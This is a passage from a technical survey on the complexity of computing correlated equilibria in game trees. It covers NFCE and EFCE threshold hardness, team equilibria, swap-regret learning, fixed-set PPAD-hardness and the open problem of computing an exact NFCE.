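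- In 20 doubt checks, one for each bit, the bit's own guesser can decline to bet or bet on its value. A correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1. The group passes only if the guesser declines.

The writer always gets 0, and the guessers get 0 unless they bet. Another player, who never moves, receives the amount that brings the total payoff to 1 if the group passes and to 0 if it fails.

To reach a total of 1, the group must pass every check, so the seventh guesser's plan must contain the correct values of the first six bits. The guesser reads this plan before play and is still willing to decline the bet on the seventh bit only if that bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given the first six. The same holds for every guesser, so the mediator must make all 20 bits fair and independent. Each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings of bits then has the same positive probability and requires a different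 plan for the writer, even though the tree has only 1,511 nodes.

An EFCE of this game reaches the same total with two joint plans. The mediator tosses one fair coin and sets all the bits to 0 or all to 1. A guesser in a doubt check has not opened the envelopes for the knowledge checks, so to that guesser the bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

A slightly worse NFCE is also easy to write down. The mediator can fix every bit at 0 and let the guessers bet on 0, which takes one joint plan and gives a total of 190/210, or about 0.905. Making the first ten bits random and fixing the rest takes 1,024 plans and raises the total to about 0.952. The lottery is so long because it must achieve the best total. Cheval and colleagues later proved that every game has some NFCE that mixes at most about N² joint plans, where N is the number of leaves.

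### From random bits to logical formulas

An algorithm might be able to decide whether a long lottery exists without writing it down, so the lottery's length alone doesn't prove that the threshold problem is hard. Cheval and colleagues prove hardness by using the bits as the truth values of a formula's variables and adding a player who checks the formula.

The formula is a list of terms, and it is true if all the literals in at least one term are true. In a third kind of check, chance picks a variable, the writer sets its value, and the formula player names a term. The group fails if that value makes a literal in the term false. The formula player doesn't know which variable chance picked, so the group passes all these checks only if the term is consistent with the values of all the variables. Each assignment that the mediator uses must then satisfy the formula. The doubt checks force the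 mediator to use every assignment, so a total of 1 is possible exactly when the formula is true under all of them.

To go further, they remove the doubt checks for some of the variables. The mediator may choose these variables freely, while the others must still look random to guessers who know all the earlier ones. Compare two statements:

- For every x, there is a y that equals x.
- There is a y that equals every x.

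The first statement is true. In its game, x comes first, so the mediator can toss a coin for x and copy the result to y. The guesser of x knows nothing about y and does not bet. In the game for the second statement, y comes first, so the guesser of x has the value of y in their plan. If y always equals x, the guesser bets and wins, and the total stays below 1. A freely chosen variable can therefore depend on earlier variables but must be independent of later random ones, which is how "there is" and "for every" work when they alternate.

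Deciding whether such a statement is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem, so the threshold problem for NFCE is PSPACE-hard. The construction needs chance moves to pick the checks, and the number of players grows with the number of "for every" variables.

In the July 2025 version, Cheval and colleagues claimed the same result for games without chance moves. They generalised the guessing contest that von Stengel and Forges used in 2008 to make the players supply the randomness. They later found that the generalised contest was not enough and withdrew the claim in the July 2026 revision. For games without chance moves, and for two-player games, the paper leaves NP-hardness as the best lower bound.

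In a 2026 HAL preprint, *The threshold problem for NFCE in extensive-form games with chance is ExpTime-complete*, Florian Horn has since proved a stronger bound for games with chance. Cheval and colleagues cite it as raising the lower bound from PSPACE-hardness to EXPTIME-hardness. No algorithm can therefore do better in the worst case than writing out the full payoff table, up to a polynomial change in the exponent. Since P and EXPTIME differ, this also rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

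### The reversal

The best correlated equilibrium is easier to compute than the best Nash equilibrium in one-shot games. It is harder to compute in game trees with chance moves and many players if the mediator recommends whole plans. Finding the best normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) in these games is EXPTIME-complete, while finding the best Nash equilibrium remains ∃R-complete.

The two problems are hard for different reasons. The conditions for a Nash equilibrium have few unknowns but multiply them together, while the conditions for an NFCE are linear but have one unknown for each joint plan. In a one-shot game, the payoff table already has an entry for every joint plan, so there are no more unknowns than entries in the input. A tree is a much shorter input. Kuhn's theorem keeps the number of unknowns small for Nash equilibria, but the best NFCE may need a lottery that is exponentially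 longer than the tree.

The reversal relies on an assumption about complexity classes. Cheval and colleagues conclude that finding the best NFCE is strictly harder than finding the best Nash equilibrium unless ∃R equals PSPACE. With Horn's result, it is strictly harder unless ∃R equals EXPTIME, which is even less likely, though nobody has ruled it out. The reversal is also limited to the games in these proofs. With two players, the threshold problem is NP-complete for Nash equilibria and at least NP-hard for NFCE, so the two could be equally hard. With three or more players and no chance moves, the known bounds even allow the best NFCE to be easier.

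This reversal does not occur for EFCE. With three or more players, its threshold problem is in NP, which is contained in ∃R, so it is at most as hard as the problem for Nash equilibria. With two players and chance moves, both problems are NP-complete. With two players and no chance moves, computing the best EFCE takes polynomial time, while finding the best Nash equilibrium is NP-hard. So whether correlation makes the best equilibrium harder to compute depends on when the players hear their advice.

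### Teams against teams

When a team faces one opponent with perfect recall, one pass through the tree finds the opponent's best response to the team's strategy, and thus the payoff that strategy guarantees. The strategy therefore serves as a certificate, which puts the threshold problem in NP for both TME and TMECor.

If the opponent is also a team, checking a strategy is itself hard, because finding the other team's best response requires solving a game like the clause game. Carminati and colleagues therefore arrived at the two higher classes from the previous section, Σ₂ᴾ for TME and Δ₂ᴾ for TMECor.

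When teammates randomise independently, the problem is to decide whether one team has a strategy that guarantees at least a given payoff against every joint plan of the other. This has the form "is there an x such that for every y", which defines Σ₂ᴾ. Koller and Megiddo had already proved in 1992 that the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for players who cannot randomise.

For teams with shared coins, a polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem if it is given the answers to a series of satisfiability questions, each of which may depend on the earlier answers. For example, suppose we list the satisfying assignments of a formula in dictionary order, with "false" before "true", and want to know whether the last one makes the final variable true. We can ask whether any satisfying assignment makes the first variable true, fix that variable accordingly, and repeat this for each remaining variable,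 using one question per variable.

A shared coin makes the problem easier because the value is then the same whichever team commits first. If one team cannot reach the threshold, the other has a lottery that keeps the first team below it whatever that team does. This lottery proves the "no" answer, so "no" answers have the same kind of proof as "yes" answers. Researchers believe that this is not true of Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems.

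The penalty shoot-out shows how the symmetry fails without a shared coin. A shooter who makes the two choices independently cannot guarantee scoring with probability 3/8. But no single goalkeeper strategy holds the shooter below 3/8, because the shooter can reply to each one and score with probability at least 1/2.

Both hardness results hold for teams with a constant number of players and for games without chance moves. The upper bound for TMECor applies to exact values, while the one for TME allows an exponentially small error because the best independent strategies may require irrational probabilities.

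This error also explains how the threshold problem can be NP-complete for a TME against one opponent, which is the team's best Nash equilibrium, but ∃R-complete for Nash equilibria with three players. The ∃R result concerns exact thresholds in games with arbitrary payoffs. The NP result concerns games in which teammates share one payoff, and it doesn't require an answer when the value is just below the threshold.

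### The threshold problem for each concept

In the table, "3 or more" means that the number of players is part of the input. The entry for EFCE, EFCCE and NFCCE without chance moves follows from the three-player clause game in the 2008 section, because the player who picks the clause can refuse the advice before or after hearing it.

| Equilibrium | Players | Chance moves | Threshold problem |
|---|---|---|---|
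| Nash | 2 | With or without | NP-complete |
| Nash | 3 or more | With or without | ∃R-complete |
| EFCE, EFCCE, NFCCE | 2 | Without | Polynomial time |
| EFCE, EFCCE, NFCCE | 2 | With | NP-complete |
| EFCE, EFCCE, NFCCE | 3 or more | With or without | NP-complete |
| AFCE, AFCCE | 2 or more | With or without | NP-complete |
| NFCE | 2 | With or without | NP-hard, in EXPTIME |
| NFCE | 3 or more | Without | NP-hard, in EXPTIME |
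| NFCE | 3 or more | With | EXPTIME-complete |
| TME, TMECor | Team against 1 | With or without | NP-complete |
| TMECor | Team against team | With or without | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| TME | Team against team | With or without | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

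## 2023 to 2026: finding one normal-form correlated equilibrium

A mediator who will accept any NFCE has an easier task than one who wants the best one. Every Nash equilibrium is an NFCE, so any algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium also finds an NFCE. In 2008, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, and separately von Stengel and Forges, left open whether computing an NFCE directly is faster. One polynomial-time algorithm finds a correlated equilibrium of a payoff table and another finds an EFCE of a tree, but nobody had one that finds an NFCE of a tree.

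The ellipsoid against hope does not help, because its dual program for NFCE has one variable for every pair of a recommended plan and a replacement plan. A player with 20 cards and two actions for each has about 1.1 trillion such pairs.

Proving the problem hard was also difficult. Because the problem always has a solution, the natural goal is to prove PPAD-hardness. But Anagnostides and colleagues point out that the known techniques for doing so fail when the solutions form a convex set. These techniques use an equilibrium to recover a solution to another problem. If two correlated equilibria encode different solutions, their average is also a correlated equilibrium and may encode neither.

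### Learners on nested time scales

The first progress came from learning. A player's swap regret is the amount they would have gained by using the best fixed rule for replacing each plan they played with another. If every player's average swap regret per round is at most ε, the record of play is an NFCE up to an error of ε, by the same argument as for trigger regret.

Blum and Mansour's 2007 algorithm reduces average swap regret to ε in roughly N log N / ε² rounds, where N is the number of plans. In a tree-form game, N is exponential in the size of the tree. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, reduced the number of rounds to a power of log N for any fixed ε.

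They start from a standard learner called multiplicative weights, which makes a plan's probability grow exponentially with the total payoff that the plan would have earned so far. This learner does nearly as well as the best fixed plan, but a rule that replaces each plan separately may still beat it. Peng and Rubinstein therefore run K copies at different speeds:

- Copy 1 updates after every round and restarts after H rounds.
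- Copy 2 updates after every H rounds and restarts after H² rounds.
- Copy k updates after every Hᵏ⁻¹ rounds and restarts after Hᵏ rounds.

In each round, the player picks one copy at random and follows it.

To see why this works, divide the T rounds into blocks of length Hᵏ, and let M_k be the total payoff from using the best fixed plan in each block. Longer blocks give less flexibility, so M₀ ≥ M₁ ≥ … ≥ M_K. Copy k starts afresh in each block of length Hᵏ and earns nearly M_k. No replacement rule can raise its payoff above M_{k−1}, because the copy uses the same lottery throughout each block of length Hᵏ⁻¹. Its swap regret is therefore at most about M_{k−1} − M_k. The average over the copies is

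[(M₀ − M₁) + (M₁ − M₂) + … + (M_{K−1} − M_K)] / K = (M₀ − M_K) / K ≤ T/K,

for payoffs between 0 and 1. The average swap regret per round is about 1/K, plus a small error from the copies themselves.

The slowest copy needs T = Hᴷ rounds, so K = log T / log H, and the regret falls only as 1/log T. Halving the error requires at least squaring the number of rounds.

Yuval Dagan, Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich independently found a very similar algorithm at the same time. They also observed that any learner that competes with the best fixed plan can replace multiplicative weights. This proves that correlated equilibria exist in certain games with infinitely many actions.

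In a tree, a player cannot store a weight for each plan. The player with 20 cards can easily avoid this by drawing the action for each card separately, because a plan's past payoff is a sum with one term per card, which makes its exponential weight a product with one factor per card. Peng and Rubinstein show that multiplicative weights also run efficiently in general trees. For a fixed ε, their method finds an approximate NFCE in polynomial time, although many researchers had conjectured that NFCEs were intractable. The running time contains a factor of (Φ log n)^O(1/ε), where Φ is the number of information sets per player and n is the number of actions at each.

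In *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games*, Peng and Rubinstein later improved the method for Bayesian games, in which players receive private information, such as a card, and then all move once. Each card gets its own learner with its own learning rate, and the number of rounds no longer depends on the number of cards.

The table shows roughly how many rounds these bounds require for an error of 0.1 when a player chooses between two actions for each card. The figures for the 2007 bound leave out constant factors, and those for the other two bounds use the constants from the 2023 analysis.

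| Cards | Blum and Mansour | Nested learners | Nested learners, separate for each card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10⁹ | 10⁸⁷ | 10⁶¹ |
| 100 | 10³⁴ | 10¹⁰¹ | 10⁶¹ |
| 400 | 10¹²⁵ | 10¹¹³ | 10⁶¹ |

The older algorithm has the best guarantee for 20 cards, and the general nested method has a better one only from around 350 cards. None of the guarantees for 100 or more cards is useful in practice. The 2023 result matters because it shows that finding an approximate NFCE is not exponentially hard when the accuracy is fixed.

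### How fast anyone can learn

Peng and Rubinstein also proved that their learners are nearly optimal in one-shot games. With n actions, some sequence of payoffs keeps every learner's average swap regret above about 1/log T until T is roughly as large as n.

This bound does not carry over directly to trees, because its adversary rewards one action at a time, and rewarding one plan in a tree also rewards other plans that share moves with it. Anagnostides and colleagues solved this problem with random strings. In their tree, the learner first picks one of several groups. The environment then picks one of n positions, and the learner names a bit there. Within a group, a plan is therefore a string of n bits. The adversary prepares many random strings and in each round rewards the learner according to how well its string matches one of them. The reward is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for agreement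 in half the positions.

Among a million random strings of 10,000 bits, there is about a 99% chance that every pair agrees in between 46% and 54% of positions. The strings therefore behave like a million separate actions, although each group has only 20,000 leaves. A learner cannot profit from a string before the adversary first uses it, because any guess matches about half of it. So a successful learner in this tree would give a successful learner in the one-shot game, which the earlier bound rules out.

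Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that an average swap regret of ε can require

exp(c · min(d^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)))

rounds, where d is the number of leaves in the learner's decision tree and c is a constant. Reaching an error that shrinks like a suitable power of 1/d therefore takes exponentially many rounds, even for a learner with unlimited computing power. The small exponents make this a statement about very large trees. If c were 1, the bound for a trillion leaves would be only about 1,300 rounds.

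This limit applies to learning, and other algorithms may avoid it. A learner discovers the payoffs round by round from an adversary who can choose them to cause regret, while an algorithm that computes an equilibrium can read the whole tree at the start. In one-shot games, for example, learners also face the 1/log T barrier, but a linear program finds an exact correlated equilibrium in polynomial time.

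Fast learning faces a second obstacle when each round must also take polynomial time. If players choose their strategies independently in each of T rounds, the record of play is a mixture of T independent profiles. Peng and Rubinstein build a three-player game that repeats a hard Bayesian game many times. When T is small, players can work out from earlier repetitions which profile is in use. They then know how the others randomise, so the correlation disappears and the play is close to a Nash equilibrium of the hard game.

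For a constant error, polynomial-time learners therefore need nearly polynomially many rounds, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in quasi-polynomial time. This bound holds even for coarse correlated equilibria. The later hardness proofs for NFCE also limit how many combinations of plans the mediator may mix, which again leaves too little correlation to avoid a Nash equilibrium.

### Fixed points and fixed sets

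The PPAD-hardness proof of Anagnostides and colleagues concerns games in which players choose points instead of plans. Let f be a continuous function from a box to itself. By Brouwer's theorem, it has a fixed point, where f(x) = x, and finding one approximately is PPAD-hard. Now let player 1 choose a point x and player 2 a point y, with payoffs

u₁ = −‖x − y‖² and u₂ = −‖y − f(x)‖².

Player 1 wants to copy y, and player 2 wants to copy f(x). In a pure Nash equilibrium, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point.

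A mediator has more freedom. The best reply to a random point under squared distance is its average. In a correlated equilibrium, every recommended x is therefore the average of the points y that come with it, and every y is the average of the values f(x) that come with it. So each recommended x is an average of values of f at recommended points. Anagnostides and colleagues call a finite set S with this property a fixed set and write the condition as

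S ⊆ conv f(S),

where conv f(S) contains all weighted averages of the points f(x) with x in S.

A fixed set need not be near a fixed point. For example, if f rotates a square by 90 degrees about its centre, the four corners form a fixed set because f maps each corner to the next, but the only fixed point is the centre.

Slowing the function down removes such cycles. Let

f_α(x) = (1 − α)x + αf(x),

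which moves each point only a fraction α of the way to its image. The fixed points stay the same. For the turning square with α = 1/2, every step shrinks the distance to the centre by a factor of about 0.71, so the corners no longer form a cycle. In general, a cycle of k points under f_α stays in a small region when α is small. By continuity, f then moves all k points in nearly the same way. But the movements around a cycle add up to zero, so each of them must be small, and every point is close to satisfying f(x) = x.

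This argument can fail when averages are involved. Suppose f_α moves each of twelve evenly spaced points on a circle outward by about 15%. Each point is then the midpoint of its two neighbours' images, so the twelve points form a fixed set even though f_α moves every one of them.

Anagnostides and colleagues solve this by using several values of α at once. They combine r copies of the box into one larger space and use a different speed in each copy. A fixed set of the combined function has a single pattern of averages, which must work at every speed. They treat this pattern as a random walk among the k points and use entropy to measure the uncertainty about the walk's position. As the time scale grows, this entropy can rise by at most log k in total, so with r scales, the rise between some neighbouring pair is at most (log k)/r.

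In the matching copy of the box, the points the walk visits from a typical start lie close together. Their movements cancel on average, and continuity makes them nearly equal, so they are all small on average. At least one point is therefore an approximate fixed point. The number of copies needs to grow only with log k, so even a large polynomial number of points adds little to the dimension. OpenAI's GPT-6.0 Astra supplied the argument that uses several scales, and Anagnostides and colleagues then simplified it.

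The proof needs a limit on the number of points relative to the accuracy. Without one, an approximate fixed set is easy to find with the method used for nonlinear deviations. Applying f about 1/ε times from any starting point gives a list of points that is a fixed set up to an error of order ε. But for any polynomial limit on the number of points, the problem is PPAD-hard at some inverse-polynomial accuracy.

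### From curved payoffs to polytopes

Payoffs in a tree are linear in each player's own strategy, but the copying game uses squared distances. The product of x and y in ‖x − y‖² is linear in each player's choice, but the term x² is not. Anagnostides and colleagues replace x² with an extra variable t, which they subtract from the player's payoff, and add linear constraints that keep t at or just above x². The player gains by making t as small as possible.

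A curve made of many straight pieces would normally need many inequalities, but here m additional variables, with a few inequalities for each, produce 2ᵐ pieces. With m = 10, there are 1,024 pieces, and t exceeds x² by less than one four-millionth. This is another polytope that has many faces but can be described briefly in more dimensions.

The result covers games in which each player's strategy set is a polytope given by an explicit list of inequalities, and payoffs are linear in each player's strategy. For any polynomial limit on the number of joint strategies in the mediator's lottery, finding a correlated equilibrium to within an exponentially small error is PPAD-hard, even with a constant number of players.

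For errors that are only polynomially small, the proof uses the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein stated in 2016. The conjecture says that in circuits of simple arithmetic gates, where values may feed back into earlier gates, it is PPAD-hard to find values that approximately satisfy all but a small constant fraction of the gates. OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture, which would make the stronger hardness result unconditional. In their version of 17 November 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues keep the conjecture as an assumption until human experts have verified the proof.

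Neither result settles the question for extensive-form games. A perfect-recall player's sequence-form strategies also form a polytope with a short list of inequalities, but its constraints are flow constraints. The constraints that imitate x² do not have this form, so the hard games are not extensive-form games.

### An exact NFCE from an approximate Nash equilibrium

In November 2026, Cheval and colleagues proved that finding an exact NFCE of a perfect-recall game is in PPAD, for any number of players. They derived the result interactively with GPT-6.2 Astra. The computation first finds an approximate Nash equilibrium, then produces a short list of joint plans, and finally solves a linear program to find exact probabilities for those plans.

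Matching pennies shows why the last stage can remove the error completely. Suppose both players show heads with probability 0.5001, which is an approximate Nash equilibrium. All four combinations of heads and tails are then possible. A linear program that chooses new probabilities for these combinations returns 1/4 for each, which is the exact equilibrium.

With many players, the list of plan combinations can be too long to write down. Suppose ten players each have 20 information sets with two actions at each. One can turn each player's behavioural strategy into a lottery over at most 21 plans, but the ten lotteries together can produce up to 21¹⁰ combinations, about 17 trillion.

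Whether a player gains by leaving a recommended plan depends on only 20 numbers for that plan, one for each dimension of the player's sequence-form polytope. Ten players with at most 21 plans each have at most 4,200 such numbers in total. By Carathéodory's theorem, a lottery over at most 4,201 joint plans can reproduce all of these numbers, and therefore the gain from every possible deviation.

Cheval and colleagues build this lottery by adding one player at a time. At each step, they pair every partial combination on the list with each of the next player's 21 plans, which gives at most 88,221 entries. A linear program then reduces the list to at most 4,201 entries without changing any of the 4,200 averages. After ten steps, the entries are complete joint plans, and the method has never had to list all 17 trillion combinations.

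The final linear program minimises the largest gain t from any deviation, using only the joint plans on the list. Duality keeps the program small, as in the EFCE program. Its optimum lies at a corner, where t is a fraction whose denominator has a known upper bound. So the minimum t is either 0 or at least some positive number η. If the approximate Nash equilibrium has an error below η, the original lottery achieves a t below η, so the minimum must be 0 and the program returns an exact NFCE.

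The necessary accuracy is extreme. In the ten-player example, η starts with more than 15,000 zeros after the decimal point. But the number of digits is still polynomial in the size of the game, and Kousha Etessami showed in 2021 that finding a Nash equilibrium to such accuracy is in PPAD.

So finding an exact NFCE is no harder than finding an approximate Nash equilibrium to that accuracy. With three or more players, an NFCE is easier to write down than an exact Nash equilibrium, whose probabilities may all be irrational. Cheval and colleagues show that every game with rational payoffs and chance probabilities has an NFCE with rational probabilities of polynomial length.

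### How a short list brings Nash back

Membership in PPAD does not show that the problem is hard. For two players, Cheval and colleagues also prove PPAD-hardness, but only when the NFCE must use no more than a certain number of joint plans. The limit is

κ = (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1),

where d₁ and d₂ are the dimensions of the players' sequence-form polytopes. Some NFCE always meets it, because each player's part of a Nash equilibrium needs at most dᵢ + 1 plans.

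The proof starts from a one-shot game whose Nash equilibria are hard to find. Suppose each player has ten actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A public coin toss determines which game they play: this one or a matching game, in which each player names one of 8,192 labels. Player 1 receives 1 if the labels match, and player 2 receives 1 if they differ.

The players name their labels bit by bit, without seeing each other's current bit, and stop at the first disagreement. This keeps the matching game to about 49,000 nodes, although there are 67 million pairs of labels. The tree has to be small because the limit κ grows with the square of its size.

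In an NFCE, each player reads their whole plan, including their label. Let p be the probability that the labels match. Player 1 could always switch to the label that player 2 is most likely to name, given player 1's plan. Obedience therefore requires p to be at least the average probability of that label, which is at least 1/8,192. Player 2 could switch to the label that player 1 is least likely to name, given player 2's plan, so p is at most 1/8,192. p is therefore exactly 1/8,192, which is possible only if each player, after reading their whole plan, considers all 8,192 of the opponent's labels equally likely.

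Entropy turns this into a limit on correlation. A uniform choice among 8,192 labels has 13 bits of entropy, so each player's plan must leave at least 13 bits of uncertainty about the other's. The limit κ is 8,201² here, about 67.3 million joint plans, and a lottery over that many has at most 26.003 bits of entropy. The information that the two plans share is at most

26.003 − 13 − 13 = 0.003 bits.

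The plans also contain the players' actions in the ten-action game, so those actions are almost independent. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event is within 0.033 of its value under independent play. If each player draws an action from their own part of the lottery, the result is a Nash equilibrium up to an error of 0.033. For a game with r actions per player, the same construction gives an error below 1/r, and finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

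The argument depends heavily on the exact limit on joint plans. With twice as many, the players could share a whole bit, enough for a coin toss to decide who yields in Chicken. The guaranteed error would rise to 0.59, which is too large to be useful when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The general algorithm for many players may use up to 134 million joint plans in this game, so its limit is also too high for the proof to work. Cheval and colleagues prove hardness for one other limit, about |V|²/36 joint plans in a tree with |V| nodes, but not for every multiple of |V|².

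### Games in which everyone sees the state

The obstacles disappear for finite-horizon Markov games with a fixed number of players. In these games, all players see the current state and choose actions simultaneously, and the game then moves to a new state, for a fixed number of stages. A plan chooses an action for every state and history, so there are again exponentially many plans. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds an approximate NFCE in time S(AH/ε)^O(n), multiplied by a factor polynomial in the length of the input's numbers. Here S is the number of states, A the largest number of actions, H the number of stages, n the number of players and ε the approximation error, so the time is polynomial in S, A, H and 1/ε when n is fixed.

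Backward induction, the natural method, fails for NFCE. It starts at the last stage, finds a correlated equilibrium at each state and uses its expected payoffs in the stage before. Suppose player 1 can stop for a payoff of 1.25 or continue to a game in which both players choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed, and if their choices differ, both get 0.

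A fair coin toss between the two concerts is a correlated equilibrium of the second stage and gives player 1 an average of 1.5. A mediator working backwards would therefore recommend continuing. But if player 1 is told in advance to choose Stravinsky, player 1 knows that continuing yields only 1, and stops. An EFCE avoids this by revealing the choice of concert only after player 1 has continued.

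The algorithm therefore uses only constant-expectation correlated equilibria, in which a player who obeys expects the same payoff whichever recommendation they receive. "Always Bach" meets this condition, but the coin toss does not. The mediator draws the recommendations for different states independently. Player 1 then learns almost nothing about future payoffs from reading the recommendations for later states, so the backward calculation is correct up to a small error.

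To find such an equilibrium, the algorithm tries every combination of the players' expected payoffs on a fine grid. Once these payoffs are fixed, the remaining conditions are linear. The grid has about (1/ε)ⁿ points, which is why the number of players appears in the exponent. If recommendations must be independent across states, the problem is PPAD-hard when there are many players, or when there are three players and the error must be exponentially small.

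The method does not extend to trees with private information. In a Markov game, everybody sees the current state, so the rest of the game can be solved without knowing how play reached it. In poker, the best way to continue depends on what each player believes about the others' cards, and those beliefs depend on earlier play, so the game after a bet cannot be solved on its own.

### The remaining gap

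As of November 2026, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an exact NFCE or proved that the problem is PPAD-hard when the number of joint plans is unlimited. The problem remains open even for two players. A polynomial-time algorithm would not contradict the hardness result for short lists if its lotteries used more joint plans than the limit κ allows.

The approximate problem is also open. Nested learners run in polynomial time only when the error ε is fixed, and no known algorithm for extensive-form games runs in time polynomial in both the size of the tree and 1/ε. The lower bound on swap regret rules out such a running time for learners that must withstand every adversary, but a central algorithm might still achieve it.

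Neither of the two existing hardness proofs settles the problem for trees. Anagnostides and colleagues allow any polynomial number of joint strategies, but their polytopes do not come from trees. Cheval and colleagues work with trees, but only under tight limits on the number of joint plans. Even a proof for trees that covered every polynomial limit would not rule out an algorithm that outputs a short program for sampling from a much longer lottery. For fixed sets, Anagnostides and colleagues have extended their hardness result to such programs, using randomised reductions.
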